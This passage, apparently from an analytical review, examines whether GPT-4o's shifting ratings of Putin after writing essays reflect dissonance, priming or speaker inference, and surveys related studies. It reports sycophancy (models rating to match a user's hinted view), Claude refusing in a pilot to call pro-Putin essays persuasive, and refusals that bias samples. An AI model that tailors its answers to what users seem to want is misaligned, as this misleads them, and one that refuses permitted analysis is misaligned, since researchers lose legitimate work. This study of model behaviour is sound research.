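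Several kinds of data could fit that description, with different consequences. If Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o's own essays moved its ratings further than identical essays from the user, that would contradict the claim that the model does not distinguish its own essays from the user's, and it would rule out pure context priming. It would not help decide between dissonance and inference about a speaker, since both predict a larger effect for the assistant's own essays.

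If they found instead that choice strengthened the effect of GPT-4o's essays but not of the user's, they would fill the empty cell in the table and have a considerably stronger argument. A general increase in responsiveness to the text could no longer explain the choice effect. Inference about the speaker could still explain it, because a freely chosen essay reveals more about its writer, here the assistant.

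A failure to reproduce the effect of the user's essays would be the most direct challenge to the letter, but also the hardest result to interpret. Cummins and colleagues report the effect in three experiments, through both the chat interface and the API, so the two teams would have to work out which difference in prompts, model version or essays caused the disagreement.

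## Why the shift was larger when a choice was offered

Context priming in its simplest form predicts no choice effect, while dissonance and inference about a speaker both predict one. The choice effect is therefore the best test of the three explanations, provided that choice produced it. Lehr and colleagues came close to holding everything else in the two prompts constant, as they write that they did, but it is hard to turn an offer into an order without changing other things.

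### The two prompts compared

Both prompts open with the same 50 words, which greet GPT-4o, explain the future study and describe an essay that presents Putin as a good or a bad leader. The table compares the rest of the two prompts for a positive essay.

| | Choice | No-Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 96 words | 84 words |
| Who picks the side | "You can freely choose" | "you must write" |
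| Reason for wanting that side | The researchers have some negative essays and "need more" positive ones | None |
| Essay requested at the end | A case for Putin as "either a good or a bad leader" | A case for Putin as "a good leader" |
| Mentions of each side after the opening | Two positive, two negative | Three positive, none negative |
| Tone | "Please" | "Please", then "I insist" |
| Who is asking | "We" throughout | "We", then "I" |

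Some of these differences would be expected to make the choice effect smaller. After its opening, the No-Choice prompt mentions only the side it asks for, so it should have produced the larger shift if the wording of the prompt primed the ratings directly. Other differences, especially the tone and the stated need, could have contributed to the effect.

GPT-4o's replies may also differ between the two conditions. When ordered to write an essay, GPT-4o responds to a message that already specifies the side, whereas when offered a choice, it picks the side in its reply. It may do so in an opening line that announces the case it will make. That line would stay in the context window and read like a commitment. Lehr and colleagues do not report how the replies began, but they posted the transcripts online, so other researchers could check this without running new conversations.

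### An order may have weakened the shift

Lehr and colleagues describe choice as amplifying the shift, but the averages would look the same if being ordered to write the essay had reduced it. Study 2 can't separate these explanations because it had no neutral request for comparison. In the Harvard Gazette, Mahzarin Banaji contrasts doing a task "under strict instruction" with freely choosing it, and the two prompts differ in both respects, since one gives an order and the other offers a choice.

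In the API pilot, Lehr and colleagues came closer to a neutral request by adding a third wording, which told GPT-4o that it had been randomly assigned to write one type of essay. Each condition had about 20 conversations. The table gives the average standardised ratings.

| Request | After a positive essay | After a negative essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 0.44 | −0.81 | 1.25 |
| Random assignment | 0.73 | −0.91 | 1.64 |
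| Choice | 1.42 | −0.73 | 2.15 |

The choice effect is 0.91 when we compare offering GPT-4o a choice with giving it an order, but only 0.52 when we compare the offer with random assignment. Changing the wording of the No-Choice prompt therefore reduced the effect by about 43%. The reduction was 25% in another branch of the same conversations, where the researchers also asked GPT-4o about its choice.

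Lehr and colleagues suggest that an order makes the lack of choice more obvious. But "I insist" might weaken the shift for some other reason. The pilot is too small to be sure that the two No-Choice wordings differ at all. The published standard errors imply a P value of about 0.06 for the 0.39 difference between the gaps. The choice effect that remains after random assignment is statistically significant (P = 0.023), so the harshness of the order probably isn't the whole explanation.

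The random-assignment result is hard to reconcile with the inferred-speaker reading. A randomly assigned essay reveals very little about what its writer thinks, so a careful reader would conclude less from it than from an essay written under an unexplained order. Yet GPT-4o's ratings moved at least as far after random assignment as after an order. The model might be making the same mistake as the people who judged the Castro essays, but then the inferred-speaker reading doesn't explain why random assignment should produce a larger gap than an order.

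Orders may make GPT-4o more cautious, which would pull its ratings towards the neutral point of 4, but this would explain only some of the leadership ratings in Study 2. After the Putin essays, the averages were closer to 4 with orders (4.22 and 3.24) than with offers (4.55 and 3.10). After a control essay, however, the average was further from 4 with the order (3.72) than with the offer (3.83).

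### Did the offer of a choice lead to better essays?

GPT-4o might write a more persuasive essay when offered a choice, and that essay would then shift its ratings more even without dissonance. To test this, Lehr and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 four questions about each of the 600 Putin essays from Study 2. Claude answered each question on a scale from 1 to 7, in a separate branch of the conversation.

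The researchers had planned to ask how persuasive each essay was. In an early pilot, Claude consistently refused to call positive essays about Putin persuasive and tended to score the more positive ones lower, so they instead asked how satisfying the argument would be to someone who shared the writer's views.

| Claude's average rating | Positive, Choice | Positive, No-Choice | Negative, Choice | Negative, No-Choice |
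|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's opinion of Putin's leadership | 6.55 | 6.42 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| How positively the essay portrays Putin | 6.41 | 6.28 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| Clarity | 6.92 | 6.87 | 6.93 | 6.97 |
| Satisfaction for a like-minded reader | 5.71 | 5.74 | 6.17 | 6.26 |

Claude's scores for the essays differed only slightly between prompts that offered a choice and prompts that didn't. When the prompt offered a choice, GPT-4o's negative essays about Putin were slightly milder and less clear, yet its ratings of him fell further. As far as Claude's scores can show, stronger essays do not explain this larger drop.

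The positive essays portrayed Putin slightly more warmly when GPT-4o was offered a choice. Claude's estimates of the writer's opinion varied much more when GPT-4o was ordered to write (a standard deviation of 0.76) than when it was offered a choice (0.28), so a few lukewarm essays may account for much of the difference between the two groups' estimates.

That question is close to the one Bem asked his observers, except that the researchers didn't tell Claude whether the writer had a choice. Claude inferred almost the same opinion from the essays in both conditions. So if GPT-4o's choice effect comes from an inference about the speaker, most of the information for that inference must be in the request.

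### What the covariate analysis can rule out

Lehr and colleagues then added Claude's scores to their regression model as covariates, which are measured variables that the model takes into account when it estimates another effect. In simplified form:

rating = a + b × essay + c × choice + d × (essay × choice) + e × Claude's scores

Here d is how much larger the gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was when the prompt offered a choice. With the covariates, the model estimates d as though essays written with and without a choice had received the same scores. If higher-scoring essays had caused the choice effect, d should have fallen towards zero. It fell by about 6%, from 0.563 to 0.528, with a standard error of 0.090 for both estimates.

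This is good evidence against the idea that choice affected the ratings by changing the four essay qualities that were scored. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that choice affected the ratings through something in the essays.

Part of the problem is that many scores are at the ends of the scale. Every average for clarity is within 0.14 of the maximum, and the negative essays average almost 1 on how positively they portray Putin. If Claude gives two negative essays a 1, the regression treats them as equal, even if one is far harsher.

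Noisy tone scores also make the correction incomplete. If differences in tone account for 0.20 of the choice effect, but half of the variation in Claude's tone scores is random, the regression would remove only about 0.10. The other 0.10 would look like an effect of choice.

More importantly, the four questions leave out most of what an essay contains. Claude did not count concessions to the other side, or record whether the reply opened with a commitment or which parts of Putin's record the essay covered. A difference in topics could plausibly explain the larger shift, because choice strengthened the effect of positive essays mainly on the Russia question. Perhaps the essays written after a choice was offered said more about Russia's national recovery, which would not necessarily change their scores for overall positivity.

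A more direct check would be to swap the essays. Researchers could take an essay that GPT-4o wrote when given no choice and place it in the assistant's turn after the Choice prompt, then place an essay written under the Choice prompt after the prompt that gave no choice. If the larger shift followed the essay to its new conversation, the essay's text would be causing it. If the shift depended on the prompt, differences between the essays could not explain it, even differences no one had measured.

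### The small general rise under the Choice wording

In Study 2, ratings after control essays were 0.105 higher with the Choice wording. Without correcting for this difference, the choice effect is 0.395 for positive essays and 0.168 for negative essays. The correction makes the two effects similar, at 0.290 and 0.273.

Both pairs add up to 0.563, so the correction doesn't change the overall choice effect, only how it is divided between positive and negative essays.

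Lehr and colleagues suggest that the general rise may come partly from the essays about Putin, since Claude rated both types as slightly more favourable to him under the Choice wording. But this can't explain the 0.105 difference between the two control groups, whose essays were about the normal distribution.

Chance is a more plausible explanation. The rise was mainly in the leadership ratings (0.117 points, P = 0.021) and was close to zero for Putin's impact on Russia and his economic policies. It was not consistent across the pilots either. Excluding the one with the memory problem, nine pilots had usable control groups. Control ratings were higher under the Choice wording in five of them and lower in four, and none of these differences was statistically significant. If there is no general rise, choice may really have mattered more for positive essays than for negative ones, which neither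 dissonance nor speaker inference predicts as a general rule.

The correction also cannot remove any effect of telling GPT-4o that the researchers needed a certain type of essay, because the control version of the Choice prompt did not mention such a need. Subtracting the difference between the control groups might still remove a general effect of the phrases "freely choose" or "I insist".

### Could GPT-4o have been agreeing with the user?

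Lehr and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o rates Putin higher if the user first calls him an underrated leader. They suspected that a request for an essay also hints at the user's opinion, and that an order does so more strongly than an offer. If so, GPT-4o's agreement with the user would widen the gap in ratings after orders and hide part of the effect of choice.

Lehr and colleagues looked into this with two pilots of 20 conversations per condition. In only one of the pilots, they told GPT-4o to disregard the essay and give its "true perceptions". Without that instruction, the gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was 15% larger with a choice than without one. With the instruction, it was 58% larger, which they took as support for their suspicion. In Study 2, which used the instruction and had far more conversations, the gap was 32% larger with a choice, so the pilots probably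 exaggerated how much the instruction increases the effect of choice.

The pilots could also mean that GPT-4o follows the instruction more fully after an order, because "you must" already marks the essay as an assignment and makes it easier to separate from a sincere opinion. The instruction would then create part of the choice effect, whereas Lehr and colleagues think it reveals an effect that was already there. A larger study with both versions of the instructions could measure how much the choice effect depends on them, but explaining why would take further tests.

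The instruction also covers only the earlier task. It tells GPT-4o not to base its answers on that task but does not mention the user's opinion, and the request remains in the context window. A model that tends to agree with users could follow the instruction as written and still give the rating the user seems to favour.

If GPT-4o was responding to signs of the user's opinion, its ratings should have shifted more after an order than after a choice, which is the opposite of the result. The order "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin" is a clearer sign of the user's opinion than the Choice prompt, which says only that the researchers are short of one type of essay. Since they already have the other type, they may well be neutral.

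A model might also respond to hints about what would be useful. The Choice prompt allows either essay, and GPT-4o nearly always wrote the one the researchers said they needed. Having followed that hint, it may be more likely to treat the ratings as another chance to supply what the researchers need. A prompt that orders a particular essay gives the model no such hint to follow. This is speculative, but it would produce a choice effect without dissonance or an inference about the assistant's opinion.

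Researchers could test whether GPT-4o was agreeing with the user's opinion by stating in each prompt, for example, that nobody on the team has a favourable view of Putin but the study needs positive essays. Agreement with the user should then lower the ratings. If choice still strengthened the effect of the essay, that kind of agreement could not be the cause. To test the usefulness explanation, they could remove the stated need from the Choice prompt and let GPT-4o write either essay, although they might then get very few positive ones.

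### A proposed experiment

The following proposed design combines three types of request with two writers. Nobody has reported running it in full, though the new data in Lehr and colleagues' reply may cover part of it.

The Choice request and the order would stay close to the originals. The new request would be a polite assignment with the same tone and stated reason as the Choice request, but it would describe the side as already fixed by the study plan. Comparing it with the Choice request would show the effect of choice, while comparing it with the order would show the combined effect of tone and the stated reason.

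Cummins and colleagues varied who supplied the essay but not whether the prompt offered a choice. In the proposed experiment, half of the conversations would have the essay in the assistant's turn. In the other half, the user would show GPT-4o the same request and essay, and say that someone else wrote the essay in response.

All six combinations would use the same essays, half of which GPT-4o had written after an offer and half after an order. This would include the swap test, because researchers could see whether the ratings depend on the request shown in the conversation or on the one GPT-4o received when it wrote the essay.

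The table shows the predicted gap between ratings after positive and negative essays. "Full" means about as large as the gap Study 2 found with a choice (2.3 standardised units), and "reduced" means about as large as the gap without one (1.8). Lehr and colleagues allow that priming may cause the shift that occurs without a choice, and the dissonance column includes that possibility. The last column shows the predictions if only the tone and the stated reason matter.

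| Writer | Request | Dissonance | Inferred speaker | Context priming | Tone and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Choice | Full | Full | Same in all six | Full |
| GPT-4o | Polite assignment | Reduced | Reduced | Same in all six | Full |
| GPT-4o | Order | Reduced | Reduced | Same in all six | Reduced |
| Someone else | Choice | Reduced | Small | Same in all six | Full |
| Someone else | Polite assignment | Reduced | Small | Same in all six | Full |
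| Someone else | Order | Reduced | Small | Same in all six | Reduced |

The polite assignment to GPT-4o is the most useful new condition. If its gap matched the gap after the Choice request, choice would explain little of the original effect. If it matched the gap after an order, tone and the stated need would not explain the effect. The API pilot suggests that the gap may fall between the two.

Dissonance and speaker inference make the same predictions when GPT-4o is the writer. Their predictions differ for essays by someone else, but a defender of speaker inference could assume some priming as well and predict a smaller gap there too. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could repeat the GPT-4o conditions with an opposing rating of Putin already in the assistant's turn. Offering a choice should still matter if dissonance is the cause, but should make almost no difference if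 speaker inference is.

The experiment would need to be larger than Study 2, which had 150 conversations per condition and a standard error of 0.090 for the choice effect. Testing whether that effect differs between the two writers involves twice as many averages, which raises the standard error to about 0.13. A difference half the size of the original choice effect (0.28) would then be easy to miss. With 300 conversations per condition, the standard error would fall to about 0.09, and the six combinations, each with two types of essay, would take 3,600 conversations. The researchers should use many wordings of each request so that the result does not depend on a particular one.

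## Tests on other models and related tasks

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Putin experiment on a model other than GPT-4o. No other study seems to have a model write an essay, vary whether it can choose the side, and then ask for its opinion. Cummins and colleagues also used GPT-4o. Lehr and colleagues offer new data in their reply, but its public summary doesn't name the model that produced them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites both the original article and the reply but is about a different tendency.

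It is unknown whether the choice effect exists in any other model. But researchers have tested parts of the design separately, including whether a model treats its own earlier text differently from someone else's, and how much its views change after it argues a position or reads a text.

### Payment and choice in Gemma 2

The closest test on another model is the dull-task simulation that Matyas and colleagues ran on Google's Gemma 2. As in the Putin studies, the participant commits to a claim and then gives a rating. But the researchers varied the payment and gave the participant no choice, inserting a memory of having agreed to praise the task.

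When they gave Gemma 2 no psychological theory to follow, both paid groups rated the task as more enjoyable than the control group did, so their statement that the model "fails to produce any attitude change" is too strong. With 50 runs per group, the differences are four to five times their standard errors. However, the smaller payment did not produce a larger shift than the larger payment.

A second question asked how much participants would like to take part in a similar experiment. The average was higher after the small payment (0.83) than after the large one (0.32), with the control group in between (0.67). Matyas and colleagues treat enjoyment as the main measure and give no standard errors for this question, so the difference may not mean much.

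They also used Gemma 2 to simulate an experiment in which participants rated three consumer products, chose one of two to take home, and rated all three again. In Jack Brehm's original 1956 study, people raised their rating of the chosen product by 0.86 points when they had first rated the two similarly, and by 0.47 when they had rated one clearly higher. Gemma 2's ratings rose by 0.20 and 0.02, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.12, so choosing a product had no detectable effect on how highly the model rated it.

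These are weak grounds for expecting GPT-4o's choice effect to be absent elsewhere. The version of Gemma 2 tested has only nine billion parameters, and the researchers asked it to play a character with an invented childhood and personality, in the third person, whereas GPT-4o answered as itself. Another simulation of the 1959 experiment, in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), had a similar problem. Its agents acknowledged the dissonance but did nothing to reduce it until the researchers rewrote the prompts to let them choose how.

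### Models stick to their own answers

Dissonance and inference about a speaker both require a model to treat its own words differently from the same words written by someone else. Cummins and colleagues doubt that models do this in any meaningful way, but studies using other tasks now provide fairly good evidence that some do.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. In a second message, they gave the model made-up advice, which they attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy, and let it change its answer. They sometimes left the first answer visible in the conversation and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

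They ran the main experiment on Gemma 3 12B, another Google model, with 2,000 questions in each of 36 variations. Then they repeated the comparison but told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different language model of similar size. The table shows how often Gemma changed the first answer.

| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
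| Advice that contradicted the first answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| First answer attributed to another model (average) | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Gemma changed its answer less than half as often when it could see that answer as when it was hidden. Seeing the same kind of answer attributed to another model made no significant difference. This is hard to justify as a use of evidence, because an answer from a separate model of similar ability should be at least as informative as a repeat of Gemma's own.

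Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was simply copying the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma then changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its original answer in place. So it was processing the question again, at least when the question was easy.

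The attribution result contradicts the general claim that language models can't use information about who wrote a text. Its implications for GPT-4o and Putin are less clear. Kumaran and colleagues seem to have run the attribution test only on Gemma, although GPT-4o also changed its answer less often when it could see that answer, in a smaller test with 500 questions per condition. Their questions have correct answers, unlike a rating of Putin. The models also always picked their own first answer, so the experiment didn't compare offering a model a choice with giving it an order.

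Kumaran and colleagues attribute the result to a "drive for self-consistency", much as Lehr and colleagues write of a motivational drive, but the data can be explained without one. A model that predicts what a speaker will say next should also assign a higher probability to "b" when that speaker has just answered "b", and the increase should be smaller when someone else gave the answer.

Other researchers have found similar effects. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in identical answers from a user. Across six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), confidence was up to 26% higher for the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. Presenting the answer as the user's made the models less overconfident. The Putin debate needs this kind of comparison.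 *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) reports that Zhuang and colleagues found that models also hallucinate details in favour of options they have chosen and distort their evaluations of neutral features. Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examines what a model's stated confidence measures.

### Opinions that a prompt attributes to the model

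*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) is closer in subject to the Putin experiment because it deals with moral judgements. The researchers inserted a position into the conversation and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. Models committed to the position far more often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement. Attributing it to the user had a smaller effect, and attributing it to another AI had the smallest.

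In some cases the model defended a position it had not initially favoured, after committing to it one round earlier. That resembles what happens after a counter-attitudinal essay. How the researchers induced the commitment did not predict whether it lasted. If the same held for essays, an offer and an order should have similar effects, which would count against a general choice effect. But an essay is a long argument, and the Putin studies measured how far a rating moved, not whether a commitment lasted.

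The effect was large in older models and much weaker in newer ones. If the Putin result comes from the same tendency, GPT-4o may have been unusually likely to show it, and a rerun on a current model could produce a smaller choice effect or none.

A model's own essay might also influence it more because the arguments suit that model better, regardless of who it thinks wrote them. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports how often one model could argue another out of a verdict. In most conditions, Claude Opus's success rate was between 15 and 57 percentage points higher against models of its own family than against others. GPT-5.4 was inconsistent and did 19 points worse against its own family in one test. The Claude result suggests that a model can sometimes produce arguments that work particularly well on models of its own family.

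If GPT-4o's essay about Putin moves its ratings further than a human's essay does, the difference could come from the label that marks the text as the assistant's, or from arguments that happen to have more effect on its ratings.

### How far views move after debating and reading

Other models' stated opinions also change after a lot of one-sided text. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them a task, and asked again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did its own research online. The table shows the percentage of stated views that changed.

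| Model | After a debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

The debates used different questions from the other two tasks, so the first column isn't directly comparable with the rest. Some of the changes may also be random variation. In the latitude experiment, Gemma sometimes changed a hidden answer even when the adviser said nothing.

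Reading is the cleaner comparison with context priming because the models' answers changed even though they had not written the texts or been offered a choice. This fits the large shift that GPT-4o showed in the No-Choice condition, and Cummins and colleagues' finding that essays from the user changed its ratings. It doesn't show that tone was responsible, since the arguments in 80,000 words of political text could also have changed the answers.

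The debates look more like essay-writing, because the researchers asked each model to take a side and defend it. But each model also read its opponent's arguments, and those may have mattered more. Geng and colleagues also collected ratings from 0 to 100. After a debate, GPT-5's ratings had moved a net average of 29.2 points away from its initial view, and Claude Sonnet 4's had moved 19.1. The researchers had looked for questions on which different companies' models disagreed, so each model probably argued for the side it already took. If so, its ratings moved away from the side it had defended and towards its opponent's, whereas GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the position it had taken in its essays. A drive for consistency that is overridden in a debate might still operate when nobody is arguing back, but it can't be very strong.

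Geng and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a view. After a debate, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases. Lehr and colleagues measured only ratings, so nobody knows whether writing an essay about Putin would affect GPT-4o's behaviour.

### GPT-4o reading its own counter-arguments

Some researchers use "cognitive dissonance" for experiments that have little to do with induced compliance. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) uses the term for how GPT-4o and four other models handle contradictory prompts. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) use it for a conflict between a model's stated view and outside evidence. Their experiment involves no essay and no choice.

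Researchers asked GPT-4o, Grok-3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-9B to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its position. The researchers showed the statement to the same model but presented it as someone else's. The stated source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the stated evidence ranged from a small pilot study to a large trial. The model then rated the claim again.

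Qi and Lerman divide the shift in the rating by the strength of the persuasion attempt:

trust elasticity = shift towards the counter-claim / (authority × evidence)

Authority and evidence are each scored from 1 to 4. GPT-4o's average elasticity was 0.11 for clearly false claims, 0.22 for exaggerated ones and 0.25 for reasonable claims in absolute language. If the shift was the same size for all 16 combinations of source and evidence, an elasticity of 0.25 means a shift of roughly 0.9 points on the scale, because 1 / (authority × evidence) averages 0.27. If stronger sources produced larger shifts, the average shift was larger than 0.9 points.

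GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved by between 0.45 and 0.79 points, depending on the essay and the wording. On claims that leave some room for disagreement, GPT-4o moved at least as far after a short statement attributed to someone else as it did after writing a 600-word essay about Putin. That makes the Putin shift look less remarkable. The comparison is loose, because a large trial backed by the World Health Organization is a good reason to change a rating. The researchers also never presented the statement as the model's own.

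Qi and Lerman also tested whether signs of uncertainty in the two open-weight models correlated with the shifts. In Qwen, the rating moved a little further when the model's stated confidence exceeded the certainty implied by its word probabilities. In Llama, it moved a little further when the spread of those probabilities changed more. Both correlations are just under 0.2, so each measure accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Neither measures discomfort, and the study shows only an association.

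### The model that conformed when told the name of the experiment

Language models' training data describes many of the experiments that psychologists now run on them. A model may therefore give a humanlike answer because it has a humanlike bias, or because it recognises the experiment and reproduces the reported human behaviour. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to distinguish these explanations by running classic experiments in a "named" version, where the prompt identified the experiment, and a "blind" version, where the same task was presented as routine work.

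Bose completed five experiments, on conformity, anchoring, framing, sunk costs and favouritism towards arbitrary groups, but none on induced compliance. Two others, on returning favours and on guessing how many people share one's opinion, did not transfer well to language models, and Bose left them out of the main results.

Bose tested the model with a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original, participants said which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers followed the group, although the right answer was obvious. In Bose's version, five scripted participants answered wrongly before the model's turn, in 120 scored trials per condition.

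With the blind prompt, none of the three models conformed in more than 1% of trials. Naming the experiment made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B, but it raised conformity in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from 0% to 83.3%. In its replies, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer.

Misjudging the lines can't explain that. gpt-oss-120B may have used information about Asch's experiment to imitate its participants, or it may have treated the phrase "conformity experiment" as an instruction to conform. Bose points out that the study can't distinguish these explanations, and proposes mislabeling the task, for instance by telling models that the conformity task is a study of anchoring.

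Bose also replaced the lines with strings of symbols, to make the task less like anything in the training data. With symbols, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell to 39.2% when the prompt named the experiment. The effect was clearer in Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named the experiment and also described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines, which could be mistaken for a replication of Asch, but in only 3.8% with symbols. Bose cautions that Llama also did worse with the symbols when it answered alone, so the drop may not be entirely due to memory.

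Lehr and colleagues never mentioned dissonance to GPT-4o, so their prompts correspond to Bose's blind version. A model could still recognise an experiment from its structure, but Bose's blind prompts included the textbook line task, and none of the three models conformed. The blind prompt also produced almost no framing effect in gpt-oss-120B, the only model Bose tested for it. The framing effect is people's tendency to prefer a sure gain to a gamble but a gamble to a sure loss. The difference between the gain and loss versions in how often the model took the sure option was 0.02 with the blind prompt and 0.62 with the named one.

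I think this is only weak evidence against the idea that GPT-4o recognised the induced-compliance method without saying so and acted out the expected result. Bose did not test GPT-4o, and nobody knows whether a request for an essay is easier to recognise than a row of lines.

### Recall in later models

GPT-4o cannot have learned the Putin result from the paper, because Lehr and colleagues collected nearly all the conversations before they released the preprint. At most, it had learned the general pattern from older work on dissonance.

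Later models may have been trained on the preprint, the PNAS article, the letters and the transcripts that Lehr and colleagues posted online. The Harvard Gazette article alone describes the request for an essay, the "hard-to-obtain material" and the direction of the result. If a model released in 2026 rated Putin higher after "choosing" to write a positive essay, it might be repeating a published finding about language models.

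Failing to find the effect would also be ambiguous, because a model's predictions about people would depend on what it had learned from. Psychology textbooks would lead it to predict that people change their views more after a free choice, while *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* would lead it to predict no difference.

Using models from before 2025 avoids the problem, but those models matter least to people using AI now. GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT. Researchers can still run Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3, which are open-weight models from 2024, but newer models have replaced them. Of the studies described here, those by Geng and colleagues and *Jagged Judges* come closest to current commercial systems. Geng and colleagues used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and *Jagged Judges* used GPT-5.4, though all three models now have successors. The best evidence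 about authorship, from Kumaran and colleagues, comes from a small open-weight model from 2025.

Researchers could run the Putin prompts on several generations of one open-weight model family, including some older than the paper. A choice effect in a 2024 version couldn't come from the paper. If the effect appeared only in versions trained after publication, recall of the paper would be a plausible explanation, though successive versions differ in many other ways.

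They could also change the content, as Bose did. Replacing Putin with an invented president would not work, as Bose's experiment on anchoring shows. Anchoring is the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull an estimate towards it. When gpt-oss-120B could already give the correct value, the number had no effect. When the quantity was fictional, the model more or less repeated the number, which was the only information it had. Ratings of an invented president would likewise follow the essay, the only information about him, whether or not the model had anything like dissonance.

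A better subject would be a real but obscure person, such as a nineteenth-century finance minister whom the model already rates consistently. The test would also have to drop the cover story and the phrase "freely choose", since both are standard in published dissonance experiments. A second version could mention cognitive dissonance by name. If that made the choice effect much larger, the researchers would at least know that the model can produce the textbook result when cued.

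Refusals could spoil any of these tests. In Bose's experiment on arbitrary groups, gpt-oss-120B declined up to 23.8% of requests in some conditions and none in others, so refusals filtered the samples unevenly. Refusals had already left Lehr and colleagues' API pilot without usable control ratings. If a newer model refused orders to praise Putin but accepted polite requests, the comparison would be biased. Researchers would need to report refusals for each condition and check that they had counted them correctly. Bose's software at first recorded refusals as formatting errors because the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the software searched for a straight one.
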